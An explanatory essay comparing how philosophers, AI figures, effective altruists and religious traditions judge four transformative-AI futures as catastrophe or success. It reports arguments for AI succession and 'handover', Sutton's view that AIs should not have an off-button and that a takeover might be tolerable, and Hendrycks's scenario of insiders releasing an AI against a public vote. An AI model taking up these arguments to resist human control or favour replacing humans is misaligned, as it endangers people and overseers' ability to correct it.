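# Do different communities classify the same transformative AI futures as catastrophe or success?

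## Four futures and three ways to disagree about them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change human life as deeply as farming or industry did. Philosophers, engineers and religious thinkers have imagined the worlds it might produce, and they disagree about which would be successes for humanity and which would be catastrophes.

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, describes one such world. Engineers build conscious artificial creatures that fall in love and write novels but lack their makers' cruelty and ageing bodies. Each human generation is smaller than the last, until there are no humans left. Nobody forces this on anyone, and the last humans live out their lives in reasonable comfort, with their artificial progeny for company.

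Shiller thinks that bringing this about would be the "good and decent thing for us to do as a species". He argues that human lives fall well short of what a life could be, and that the land, energy and effort that sustain them could sustain beings who live far better. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay against the influence of utilitarian ethics inside AI companies, treats much the same end state, a cosmos of blissful AIs with no humans in it, as a disaster to prevent, even though it accepts that the AIs' bliss would be real.

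Shiller and the essay describe somewhat different futures, though. Shiller imagines humanity dwindling voluntarily, while the essay's concern is a small group of insiders who gamble with everyone else's survival. This kind of mismatch is common. On October 5, 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a "great success condition for a biological bootloader" (the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), which reproduces the exchange, reports that many others read it the same way. But the post does not mention what happens to humans, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026)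 reported that Musk still had concerns about AI safety. Musk and Marcus may have been judging different futures.

### The four test futures

To compare verdicts, one has to hold the future still. Four descriptions cover most of the ground.

In the *enhancement* future, most people have edited genes and brain implants. Enhancement means changing a healthy body or brain to exceed normal human abilities, so restoring a sick person to health does not count.

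In the *uploading* future, most people have left their bodies and live as software. Mind uploading means copying or transferring a person's mind from the brain into a computer. Nobody has done it, and philosophers dispute whether the software would be the same person or only a good likeness.

In the *full automation* future, AI does all the work and people live well on its output. Humans still exist and remain biological, but the economy no longer depends on them for anything.

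In the *replacement* future, no humans remain and conscious AI systems live good lives. The scenario doesn't specify how the humans disappeared, which matters a lot to some people judging it.

Writers on the subject often mix these together. The physicist Max Tegmark set out twelve scenarios in his book *Life 3.0*, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarised them for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology. In his "Egalitarian Utopia", property is abolished and humans, cyborgs and uploads live side by side on a guaranteed income. A reader who dislikes it could be objecting to the implants, the uploads or the abolition of property. AIs replace humans in at least two of the scenarios. In "Descendants", the AIs give humanity a graceful exit, and people regard them much as proud parents regard a gifted child. In "Conquerors", the AIs get rid of people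 because they consider them a nuisance.

The futures need separate verdicts because people can accept one and reject another. James Hughes, a transhumanist (someone who favours using technology to transcend human limits), spent fifteen years defending radical enhancement against the bioethicist Nick Agar, who feared it would produce a hostile alien overclass. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026), Hughes still defends gradual and democratic human enhancement, but now thinks Agar's arguments make a strong case against building completely alien machine minds. Émile Torres, a critic of Silicon Valley's visions of the future, finds the same split among the people Torres criticises. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres writes that most of them want posthumans to take over from our species, but want those posthumans to be transformed versions of human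 beings. Many of them reject successionism, the view that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or good.

### The value judgment inside "existential catastrophe"

The standard term for the worst outcomes is *existential catastrophe*, meaning an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's much-cited definition covers the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord defines it more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent, though she and others have proposed alternatives.

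The word "desirable" in Bostrom's definition expresses a value judgment, and Ord's definition also requires one. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) counts as existential catastrophes not only extinction and the permanent collapse of civilization but also an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives but is stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value". An observer could establish that a civilization is intact, and perhaps even that it will never change, but could not establish by observation that it has little value.

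A less obvious judgment is whom the definition covers. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord as writing that his focus on humanity is not supposed to exclude "successors to Homo sapiens". Greaves goes further. She writes that if AI replaced us as the dominant kind of being on Earth, this "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view", so long as the AI had the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. She adds that even a takeover by AI without sentience might not be a catastrophe if that AI went on to create large numbers of other beings who lived well.

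On this reading, the replacement future is not an existential catastrophe, because intelligent life that began on Earth continues and flourishes. Someone who thinks human survival matters in its own right can read "humanity" in Ord's sentence as meaning humans and reach the opposite conclusion. According to AI Frontiers, staff at Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes wrote "x-risk" for threats to Earth-originating intelligent life of any kind and "hx-risk" for threats to humans specifically. A future of happy AIs and no people scores high on hx-risk and close to zero on x-risk.

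Separate labels add clarity but do not settle the dispute. Greaves points out that people with different values can agree on which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad those events are, or agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. She sees no clear advantage in either way of using the term. Anyone comparing two groups needs to know which one the groups are using, since a person can call an outcome extinction without meaning it as criticism.

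### Expectations, values and where the line falls

When one person calls a future a catastrophe and another calls it a success, they may disagree about what would happen, how good or bad it would be, or how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe.

Differences in expectations explain more of the disagreement than they seem to. Shiller's argument rests on two explicit assumptions: that artificial minds can resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that engineers will find it fairly easy to leave out human vices. A reader who doubts that computers can have experiences will imagine Shiller's future as a world of machines with no one there to enjoy it. That reader could share all of Shiller's values and still call the outcome a catastrophe. The replacement future described above stipulates conscious AIs with good lives to remove this doubt, but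 people do not always set their doubts aside when asked.

The best-known example of a disagreement about values is a conversation between Musk and Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. Musk described it under oath in 2026, in the trial over his lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page answered this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived. Musk called that insane, and Page called him a "speciesist", according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Fortune (2026) explains the word as meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. This is Musk's version of a private talk from about a decade earlier, so it is weak evidence of what Page believes. But it clearly shows the form of the disagreement, because Musk's question fixed the outcome in advance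 and left them to argue mostly about whether that outcome would be good or bad.

Real arguments usually mix these kinds of disagreement. In September 2025 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why he thinks succession to AI, or to people augmented by it, is inevitable. He argued that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion, but the two disagreed about how to feel about it. Sutton encouraged people to see AIs as offspring and be proud of them, though he allowed that one could also say they are not us and "we should be horrified". To him it felt like a choice. Patel replied that seeing AIs as kin does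 little to settle the matter, because people would rightly worry about handing power to a future generation of humans if they expected that generation to be Nazis. His worry was partly about values and partly a prediction about what the successors would be like, and he and Sutton never fully separated the two.

The third way to disagree is over how large a loss counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves's preferred definition requires the permanent loss of a "large fraction" of the expected value of humanity's future, where immediate, painless extinction has a value of zero. She does not say how large the fraction must be. Suppose the future we now expect is worth 100, and two people agree that some automated world would be worth 30. Both see a loss of 70%. If one draws the line at a 50% loss and the other at 90%, the first will call that world an existential catastrophe and the second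 a severe disappointment, even though they agree on the facts and values.

Which side of the line a future falls on also depends on how much better a person thinks the best future could be. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, an essay on what a near-best future would require, separates "easygoing" views, which regard a wide range of futures as close in value to the best feasible one, from "fussy" views, which do not. It tests these views with a choice between a certain "common-sense utopia" and a gamble that has a one-in-ten chance of bringing the best possible future and otherwise ends in human extinction within a few centuries. Intuition strongly favours the certain option, but the essay argues that this intuition is mistaken. Because the essay measures value by such gambles, anyone who prefers the gamble must value the common-sense utopia at less than a tenth of the best case. Someone with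 a fussy enough view could therefore conclude that the full automation future, with everybody fed, free and content for good, loses most of the value humanity could have had. By the plain-words definition above, that would make it an existential catastrophe.

### Ratings are not verdicts

Much of the evidence on what groups think consists of ratings, such as an average score for how good or how worrying a future seems. A *classification* is a verdict that a future is a catastrophe or a success. Two groups can give a future different average ratings and still classify it the same way.

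Suppose people rate futures on a scale from 0 to 10, where anything below 3 is a catastrophe and anything above 7 is a success. (The numbers here are invented.) One group gives the enhancement future an average of 5.8 and another gives it 4.6. With a few thousand respondents, that gap would easily be statistically significant, and journalists might well report that the groups are divided. But if most answers are near the averages, both groups are mostly lukewarm, and hardly anyone in either has called enhancement a catastrophe or a success. Averages can also hide disagreement. If everyone in one group answers 5 and another group splits evenly between 1 and 9, both groups average 5, but only the second is bitterly divided.

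So the spread of answers matters more than the mean, and asking people directly whether a future would be a catastrophe or a success is better still. Questions about worry or approval are less direct, since a person can worry about a future without thinking it would be a catastrophe.

Rankings are even weaker evidence of what people would call a catastrophe. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the large laboratories. He expected a benevolent AI to end up ruling humanity permanently. He told her this was not his preferred outcome, but it was much better than what he feared most, "which is that we might all die". We can tell which outcome he prefers, but not whether he would call permanent rule by AI a catastrophe. Teslo was plainly alarmed by the remark, but she too could prefer AI rule to everyone dying.

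### Communities, and whose values AI should serve

Here, a community is any group whose members share something that might shape their verdict, such as a religion, a political party or leaning, a country, a profession like AI research, or an ideology like utilitarianism or transhumanism. These groups overlap, so a difference between two countries may really be a difference in religion. Members of the same community also disagree with each other. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has estimated that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and about 5% because they expect it to be fitter to survive, AI Frontiers reports. These are one person's estimates, but even if they are right, at least 85% of the profession holds neither view. A community can contain unusually many successionists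 while most of its members still classify replacement as a catastrophe.

These verdicts are useful for *value specification*, which means deciding which goals or values an AI system should serve and stating them so that the system can follow them. Sutton asked Patel whether there are any values everyone can agree on. Patel did not think so, but pointed out that parents teach children honesty and integrity without settling what true morality is, and suggested a similar target for AI. But honesty would not settle whether a powerful system should help humanity dwindle away in comfort, and Shiller and his critics would want it to do opposite things. For now, the people who write the specifications work at a handful of companies, and AI Frontiers complains that their beliefs are "far from representative of the wider population".

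## The view that a future beyond humanity can be a success

Most arguments for a future beyond humanity come from three groups. Transhumanists hold that people should be free to outgrow their biological limits. Total utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever or whatever experiences it. Successionists hold that more intelligent machines are humanity's rightful heirs. Some people belong to more than one group, and critics often treat all three as one, but the groups would count different futures as successes.

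### Freedom to outgrow biology

The transhumanist case starts from things that nearly everyone wants. People take medicine to live longer, study to understand more and look for ways to be less miserable. Transhumanists see no reason why longer life, greater understanding and less misery should stop being good beyond the level a healthy human reaches today. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom argued that it could be very good for people to become "posthuman", meaning that they gain a capacity for health, thought or feeling far beyond what any present human can attain without new technology.

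On this view, people have no special duty to keep their brains as they inherited them. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that human pleasure and pain evolved to promote reproduction rather than wellbeing. Hunger limits how much pleasure people get from food, and boredom reduces most other pleasures. Pain may also be more intense than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever reproducing again, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Shulman and Bostrom expect advanced technology to let humans improve this balance, though they warn that a radical enough change could destroy a person's identity.

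Transhumanists differ over how much of the body to keep. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes an exchange in which the investor Peter Thiel told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he wanted technology to let people transform their hearts, minds and entire bodies. But Thiel did not want to be uploaded, because he would rather have his body than "a computer program that simulates me". When Douthat asked whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated for some time and then said yes.

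The inventor Ray Kurzweil is much less attached to biology. Bakewell, in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually Means to Be “Human”*, quotes his prediction that "vastly expanded human intelligence (predominantly nonbiological) spreads through the universe". Kurzweil calls this intelligence human even though most of it would run on machines, so he can describe the outcome as humanity growing. The roboticist Hans Moravec was more willing to accept a future without humans. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described how people might move their minds into machines, but he also expected intelligent robots to become independent, as grown children do, while their human parents faded away.

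### Wellbeing in any substrate

To a total utilitarian, an hour of joy adds the same value to the world whether the mind that feels it runs on neurons or silicon. Shulman and Bostrom explore where that idea could lead, although they also examine other moral theories and do not commit to this one.

They assume that a suitably built AI could be a digital mind, meaning a computer system capable of subjective experience. They suggest that if such a mind functions as a human mind does and has the same experiences, it has the same moral status. They then ask how much wellbeing each kind of mind could get from a given amount of energy or money. They call "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources" a *super-beneficiary*. Philosophers had previously used the term "utility monster", after Robert Nozick's thought experiment about creatures who gain far more from other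 people's sacrifices than those people lose.

The paper lists nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, several of which concern the resources a life requires. Computers can copy software in moments, so a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a lifetime as a human population does in centuries. Digital minds may also need less energy. In the paper's hypothetical example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than humans, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. The extra speed needs extra hardware, but a human who becomes a thousand times richer cannot buy a thousand times more life.

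Most of the other ways a digital mind could have more wellbeing than a human depend on what wellbeing is. If it is pleasure, engineers could design minds that feel pleasure more of the time, or more intensely than any human brain can. If it is getting what one wants, they could give a mind wants that are easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. They might also give it stronger wants than any human has, though there is no agreed scale for comparing the strength of different minds' wants. If wellbeing consists of goods like knowledge, friendship and moral virtue, a digital mind could have more of each. Engineers could also build minds of whatever size turns resources into wellbeing most efficiently, and it would be a coincidence if that were human size.

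The argument does not depend on all nine, so a reader can find the fourteen stars absurd and still accept the point about living costs. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to a different weakness. A super-beneficiary is defined as a single being who gets more out of resources than a human does, but fast copying only makes digital minds more numerous. Copies with ordinary lives would outweigh humanity only through their numbers, as a large country outweighs a small one. The distinction makes no difference to a total utilitarian, who cares about the sum of wellbeing, but it matters to anyone who doubts that numbers alone decide whose claims come first.

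Shulman and Bostrom note that, if super-beneficiaries are possible, many views which value creating good new lives would count a failure to create super-beneficiaries as an existential catastrophe. On such a view, the full automation future could be a catastrophe if humans kept all the resources for themselves. People can avoid this conclusion by holding, in the philosopher Jan Narveson's phrase, that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". Then nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, and there is a duty not to create them if they would harm people already alive. But a strict version of Narveson's principle also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and most people reject that.

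Once super-beneficiaries exist, Narveson's principle no longer protects humans, because it applies to super-beneficiaries too. Shulman and Bostrom say that a simple utilitarian would have to transfer everything to them and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". Other moral views can also disadvantage humans. Suppose a government pays every citizen, human or digital, the same basic income. As digital minds multiply, the payment falls until humans cannot live on it. If the government instead spends each dollar where it does the most good, it will buy a year of life for a digital mind before it buys a day for a human. If each mind has one vote, the digital majority would control the budget under either policy.

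The authors' way out is a compromise. They compare three ways to divide the world's resources:

- (A) everything goes to humans;
- (B) everything goes to super-beneficiaries;
- (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For a total utilitarian, (C) is about 99.99% as good as (B), because value rises in proportion to the resources super-beneficiaries receive. For ordinary humans, the paper estimates that (C) could be more than 90% as good as (A), because digital minds would make the world much richer. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times everything humanity owns today, and most people would have little use for more. Both sides should therefore be willing to give up some chance of their favourite outcome for a better chance of (C).

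Such a bargain would be harder to keep than to make, because humans would be a tiny, slow minority who depended on the goodwill of everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement. They compare humans to other minorities whom societies protect at some expense, including white rhinos and the British royal family. They also ask whether it is right to engineer a mind to consent, and tentatively answer that programmers must give an AI some preferences, so they may as well choose ones with good consequences.

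### Intelligence as humanity's heir

Successionists tend to argue from the history of the universe. In his conversation with Patel, Sutton described four great stages: dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed beings. Parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works, but designers who do know can change it deliberately and fast. Sutton therefore sees AI as the high point of humanity's very old effort to understand itself. In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, he said that people should embrace this next step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

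He has moral arguments too. In an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked a journalist whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing, since he thinks of AIs as offspring. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he thinks it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and would regard some of them more as citizens, though he would not extend this to some systems, such as self-driving cars. He told Patel that humans should not feel entitled to the future just because they were here first. He also said he wanted change to be voluntary.

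That last remark is hard to reconcile with what Sutton has said about the worst case. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book against building superintelligence, quotes him in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*. He imagines AIs that take over and kill everyone, then asks whether it is "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". People killed in a takeover would not have agreed to it. Perhaps he thinks a voluntary succession would be better but a violent one still tolerable. He attached a condition in another remark, quoted by AI Frontiers, saying that human extinction would be OK if humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

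Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos, puts more weight on intelligence itself. He argues that anyone who wants more of it in the universe should not stay "perpetually anchored to the human form". According to AI Frontiers, accelerationists also value complexity and the use of energy. Page's position is known only through other people's accounts. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* cites Tegmark's book, in which Page calls digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution at a 2015 birthday party for Musk. Torres quotes a longer version, which adds that if humans let digital minds be free, the outcome is "almost certain to be good". If Tegmark remembered correctly, Page was making a confident prediction as well as a value judgment, and someone could share his values but think the prediction reckless.

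Critics object that the likely winner of a contest need not deserve to win, and AI Frontiers calls accelerationism a "might makes right" ideology. This objection applies to any successionist who argues only from fitness or inevitability. It applies less clearly to Sutton, who told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. He is optimistic because he thinks understanding and intelligence are worth having and humanity's own record is poor. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, requires moral value as well as capability. His "worthy successor" would be an AI with so much of both that people would gladly let it determine the future of life.

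### Where the three views part

Transhumanists differ most sharply from the others over a future in which AIs replace humans. A transhumanist who wants to live for a thousand years gets nothing from a world in which AIs do so instead. Torres observes that many transhumanists want an AI obedient enough to help them merge with machines or upload their minds. Torres nonetheless calls the whole family of views pro-extinctionist, because even the transhumanist plan could leave no *Homo sapiens* behind. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) rejects a related grouping and calls the symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism false.

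Total utilitarians would accept the replacement future as described, because its AIs are conscious and live well. If the AIs felt nothing, the same future would contain no wellbeing, however much science they did, but a successionist who values intelligence for its own sake could still call it a success. Shulman and Bostrom also note that if a mind's wellbeing grows more slowly than the resources it needs, the greatest total would come from vast numbers of tiny minds. A utilitarian could then count a galaxy full of blissful minds no cleverer than insects as a success, even though it would lack the greater intelligence that some successionists hope for.

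Others set several conditions. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks whether AI successors would be conscious, be distinct individuals, and care about things like art and philosophy. According to Torres, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has said he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get godlike beings who care about each other and have fun. Yet he is among the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, because he expects it to kill everyone and leave no such beings behind. A person's view of an ideal successor may therefore reveal little about whether they want anyone to build one.

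### How common the views are near AI development

The best figures come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has many members in AI safety. In two consecutive years, the EA Survey asked members whether they agreed that what digital minds and other nonbiological beings experience will account for most of the future's expected value. The later results were as follows.

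| Respondents | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22.2% | about 47% |
| Most highly engaged in the movement | 32.7% | 33.6% |
| Rated AI risk a top priority | 36.6% | 29.6% |

Agreement was therefore much higher among people who put AI risk first, though still short of a majority. But the statement is partly a forecast, so someone could agree because they expect digital minds to be very numerous and still want humans to survive alongside them. Uploaded humans would also count as digital minds. The 36.6% figure is therefore not the share who would accept humans being replaced. It also doesn't describe AI developers, since many people who worry about AI work elsewhere.

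There are only guesses about how common this view is among AI professionals, including Critch's estimates of 10% and 5%, which do not come from a survey. Torres quotes the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier as saying he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out people. Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, had overheard people say it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but successionism did not seem popular to her.

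She found much more support for "handover", in which humans survive but AI directs the future. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports her estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. This figure is also a guess, and it concerns a different future. Even among sympathisers, successionists seem to see themselves as outsiders. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox newsletter, describes a New York symposium on worthy successors at which Brad Carson, a former congressman, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. The organiser, Faggella, replied that this was probably the only room in the country where a majority would disagree with him.

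### The charge of suicidal compassion

In a September 2026 essay in AI Frontiers, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that utilitarians endanger humanity more than accelerationists do. He thinks utilitarians are more common among AI leaders, and that their talk of wellbeing makes an extreme view sound kind. He does not accuse them of wanting people dead, but he fears what they would do if they had to choose between human control and AI wellbeing. For example, if the public voted to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge, insiders at an AI company might believe that their system would govern better and that human rule would deprive future AIs of an enormous amount of happiness. They could release the system anyway and accept some risk of human extinction. Hendrycks calls this an insider threat and wants the US government to block it.

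Much of the evidence in Hendrycks's essay consists of personal ties, such as marriages and a shared house that connect Anthropic's staff to founders of effective altruism. These ties show that people in the company know the movement's ideas, but they are weak evidence of how anyone would act in his scenario. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

The people Hendrycks criticises have several replies. He describes the 0.01% for humans in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise as a terrarium, and takes it as a sign of utilitarian priorities. But Shulman and Bostrom also warn that a naive way of respecting digital minds "could be disastrous for humanity". They say that someone unsure which moral theory is right should probably set aside resources for existing humans, even if they think it likely that giving everything to super-beneficiaries would be better.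 A utilitarian who reasons this way would not risk humanity's future on the assumption that their theory is right. Hendrycks can answer that the compromise may not be available when it is needed, and Shulman and Bostrom themselves regard making it last as the harder problem.

Supporters of handover can object that Williams conflates rule by AI with the replacement of humans. He cites the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who favours handing control to philosophically reflective AIs. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, written under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog (2026), Adelstein supports doing so only once the AIs are "aligned, coherent, and well-tested", and his proposal does not require humans to disappear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects even handover. In November 2026 he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro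 (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Williams does not believe him, and argues that Amodei's earlier writing and the statements of other Anthropic leaders suggest otherwise.

Sutton told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, because other people want different futures and this leads to conflict. He meant this as an argument against controlling AI too tightly, but it applies equally to a company that imposes AI successors on everyone else.

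Hendrycks's alternative, which he calls Eigenism, weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. Under this view, parents may put their children first, and humans may put humanity before AIs. Shulman and Bostrom considered a similar principle in 2020 and found that it might not favour humans for long. An AI that works with someone every day as an adviser or assistant could be more closely connected to that person than a human stranger on the other side of the world.

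## The view that the same future would be a loss

Shiller's future has no victims, so anyone who calls it a catastrophe must think that a world can lose something valuable even if everyone in it is content. Religious thinkers have the most experience arguing this, because most religions teach that life has a purpose beyond contentment.

### The image of God

Christian objections usually begin with the Book of Genesis, where God creates human beings in his own image. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), by the Vatican departments for the Doctrine of the Faith and for Culture and Education, calls intelligence an essential aspect of that image. It also denies that human and artificial intelligence are the same kind of thing, so its view doesn't help successionists argue that a more intelligent machine would be more like God. Human intelligence belongs to a whole person with a body, a history and relationships,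 whereas AI performs tasks. Even a future system that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature", according to the document. Shiller assumes the opposite, so he and the Vatican disagree here about what machines can be.

Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, rely less on that question. Christianity Today (2019) reported on an early statement from their ethics commission, whose twelve articles each set out biblical affirmations and denials about human nature and AI. The denomination's annual meeting later adopted a resolution, the Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* (2023), which bases people's intrinsic value on their bearing God's image. It criticises ideas of humanity "rooted merely in human capabilities rather than in divinely granted ontological status", according to Baptist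 Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* (2023). On this view, humans have their standing because God gave it to them, whatever they can or cannot do. If so, an artificial creature that loved better and suffered less would still have no claim to take their place.

This doctrine does not by itself require humans to go on existing, and in Shiller's story nobody is killed. To condemn a voluntary decline, Christians can point to Genesis, where God gives humans the task of "tilling" and "keeping" the earth. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), which Pope Leo XIV approved for publication, describes people as stewards who must answer to God for the world he entrusted to them. If so, people who handed the world to their machines and died out would have failed in their duty to God.

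Some believers may not worry about being replaced, because they do not expect God to allow it. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the church needs to engage* quotes the 2019 statement's assurance that "nothing will ever supplant the image of God". A believer who trusts that promise could report little fear of AI and still regard a world without humans as the worst thing imaginable.

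### A gift that people should not exchange

The Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, accepts the wish to become more than human as part of human nature. It uses Dante's word *transumanar* for the kind it approves of, in which people pass beyond their limits through union with God. It rejects any "surpassing" that means replacing or suppressing the human. It writes that humanity needs to be saved, which means "respected as a gift from God and not replaced".

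The Commission is more cautious than hostile about enhancement. It welcomes medical progress and leaves open how far people may go in improving their abilities, provided they balance what is technically possible against what is "humanly sensible". But it suspects that many enhancers are motivated by resentment of human life as it is. It fears a culture that accepts people only if they become more perfect, and it cites disabled people, whose lives show that dependence and vulnerability are part of everyone's experience. It also fears a split between an upgraded elite and a "primitive" humanity with no future. Most people have the upgrades in the enhancement future, which eases the last worry but leaves the others.

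The Commission would not consider contentment enough, because it thinks people find fulfilment in answering a call from God and giving themselves to others. It lists escape into "a fictitious infinity" as one way people cope with knowing they are finite. A civilization of cheerful, ageless people who had stopped looking for anything beyond themselves would fit that description well.

### Uploading as a false resurrection

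Catholic teaching is much less compatible with uploading. The dicasteries, quoting the Catholic catechism, write that spirit and matter in a person "are not two natures united, but rather their union forms a single nature". The soul is what makes matter into a living human body, so engineers could not transfer it to a computer. Catholics believe that the soul survives death, but in an incomplete state until God raises the body.

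Mladin (2024), in *AI and the Afterlife*, a report for the British religious think tank Theos, makes a wider Christian case. He argues that plans for uploading rest on the assumptions that the mind is only the brain, that the mind is the whole person, and that the body is dispensable. He challenges the first assumption by citing the brain's chemistry and the gut's own nervous system, which a faithful copy might also have to include. He challenges the other two with research suggesting that people think with their bodies and form their identities through relationships. He also cites the theologian Noreen Herzfeld's observation that folklore has always treated minds without bodies, or ghosts, as a horror.

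Even an upload that worked would fall short of what Christians hope for. Mladin grants that transhumanists and Christians both want release from a decaying body. But transhumanists treat the new body as a project to complete and want life to last indefinitely, while Christians expect to receive the new body as a gift and are promised a better kind of life. Christians also understand death as separation from God, which no computer could repair. They see death, too, as "a passageway to a higher mode of existence", so a person who put it off for a million years would only have delayed reaching that existence.

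Some of Mladin's technical objections would no longer apply if engineers solved the problems he raises. He quotes the physicist and theologian John Polkinghorne, who thought of the soul as an immensely complex pattern of information in the matter of the body. Mladin admits that this resembles Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern. If Polkinghorne and Kurzweil are right, it is hard to see why a machine could never hold the pattern. Mladin answers that each person is so entangled with other living things that uploading one person would mean uploading the cosmos, which only God could do. This claim seems too strong, since people survive transplants, exile and the loss of everyone they know.

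Theos's polling suggests that his unease is common in Britain. In 2023, 67% of respondents disagreed that they would like to create a digital version of themselves to live on after death. But a digital version could be just a chatbot, so the answers are weak evidence of how people view conscious uploads.

### Believers who want to go further

Other believers think God wants people to use technology in this way. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006 and independent of the Latter-day Saint church, affirms that science and technology are among the means God has ordained for human exaltation, including immortality and resurrection. Latter-day Saints already believe that humans can become like God, and their scripture describes spirit as a refined form of matter, so they face fewer doctrinal obstacles than Catholics do. *‘Through Valley of the Shadow of Death’* (2025), an article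 in the journal *Religions*, reports that the Christian Transhumanist Association calls science and technology expressions of a "God-given impulse to explore and discover". The nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fedorov went further than either group, arguing that the living have a duty to their ancestors to raise all the dead by scientific means.

Religious transhumanists often claim Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, as a forerunner. He believed that evolution was drawing all minds together towards an "Omega Point", which he identified with Christ. The *Religions* article points out that for Teilhard nobody reaches Omega without dying, and that he called death the "agent of that definitive transformation", so his idea is not the simple endorsement of uploading that it can seem to be. On this reading, uploading does not defeat death, because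 there is a "death gap" between the end of biological life and the start of digital life, which people should accept as necessary for transformation.

That conclusion fits some methods of uploading better than others. In the destructive method, technicians freeze a brain and analyse it layer by layer, so someone clearly dies. In the gradual method, tiny devices replace neurons a few at a time, and it is less obvious when anyone would have died.

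### Jewish, Islamic, Confucian and Buddhist views

Jewish tradition contains one of the oldest arguments for improving the body. In a rabbinic story, a Roman governor asks Rabbi Akiva whether God's works or human works are finer. Akiva shows him raw grain and baked cakes, and uses the comparison to defend circumcision, arguing that God leaves the world unfinished so that people can complete it. There is less support for mind uploading in the Talmud, which compares body and soul to a blind man and a lame man who rob an orchard together, the lame man riding on the blind man's shoulders. Body and soul each blame the other, so God reunites them and judges them as one.

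Muslim jurists make a distinction similar to the one between treatment and enhancement. In the Quran, Satan vows to make people alter God's creation, and many jurists cite the verse against cosmetic changes to a healthy body. But according to a hadith, a report of Muhammad's words or deeds, he told a man who had lost his nose in battle to wear one made of gold. Jurists who follow both texts can accept an implant that restores sight but object to one that adds a new sense.

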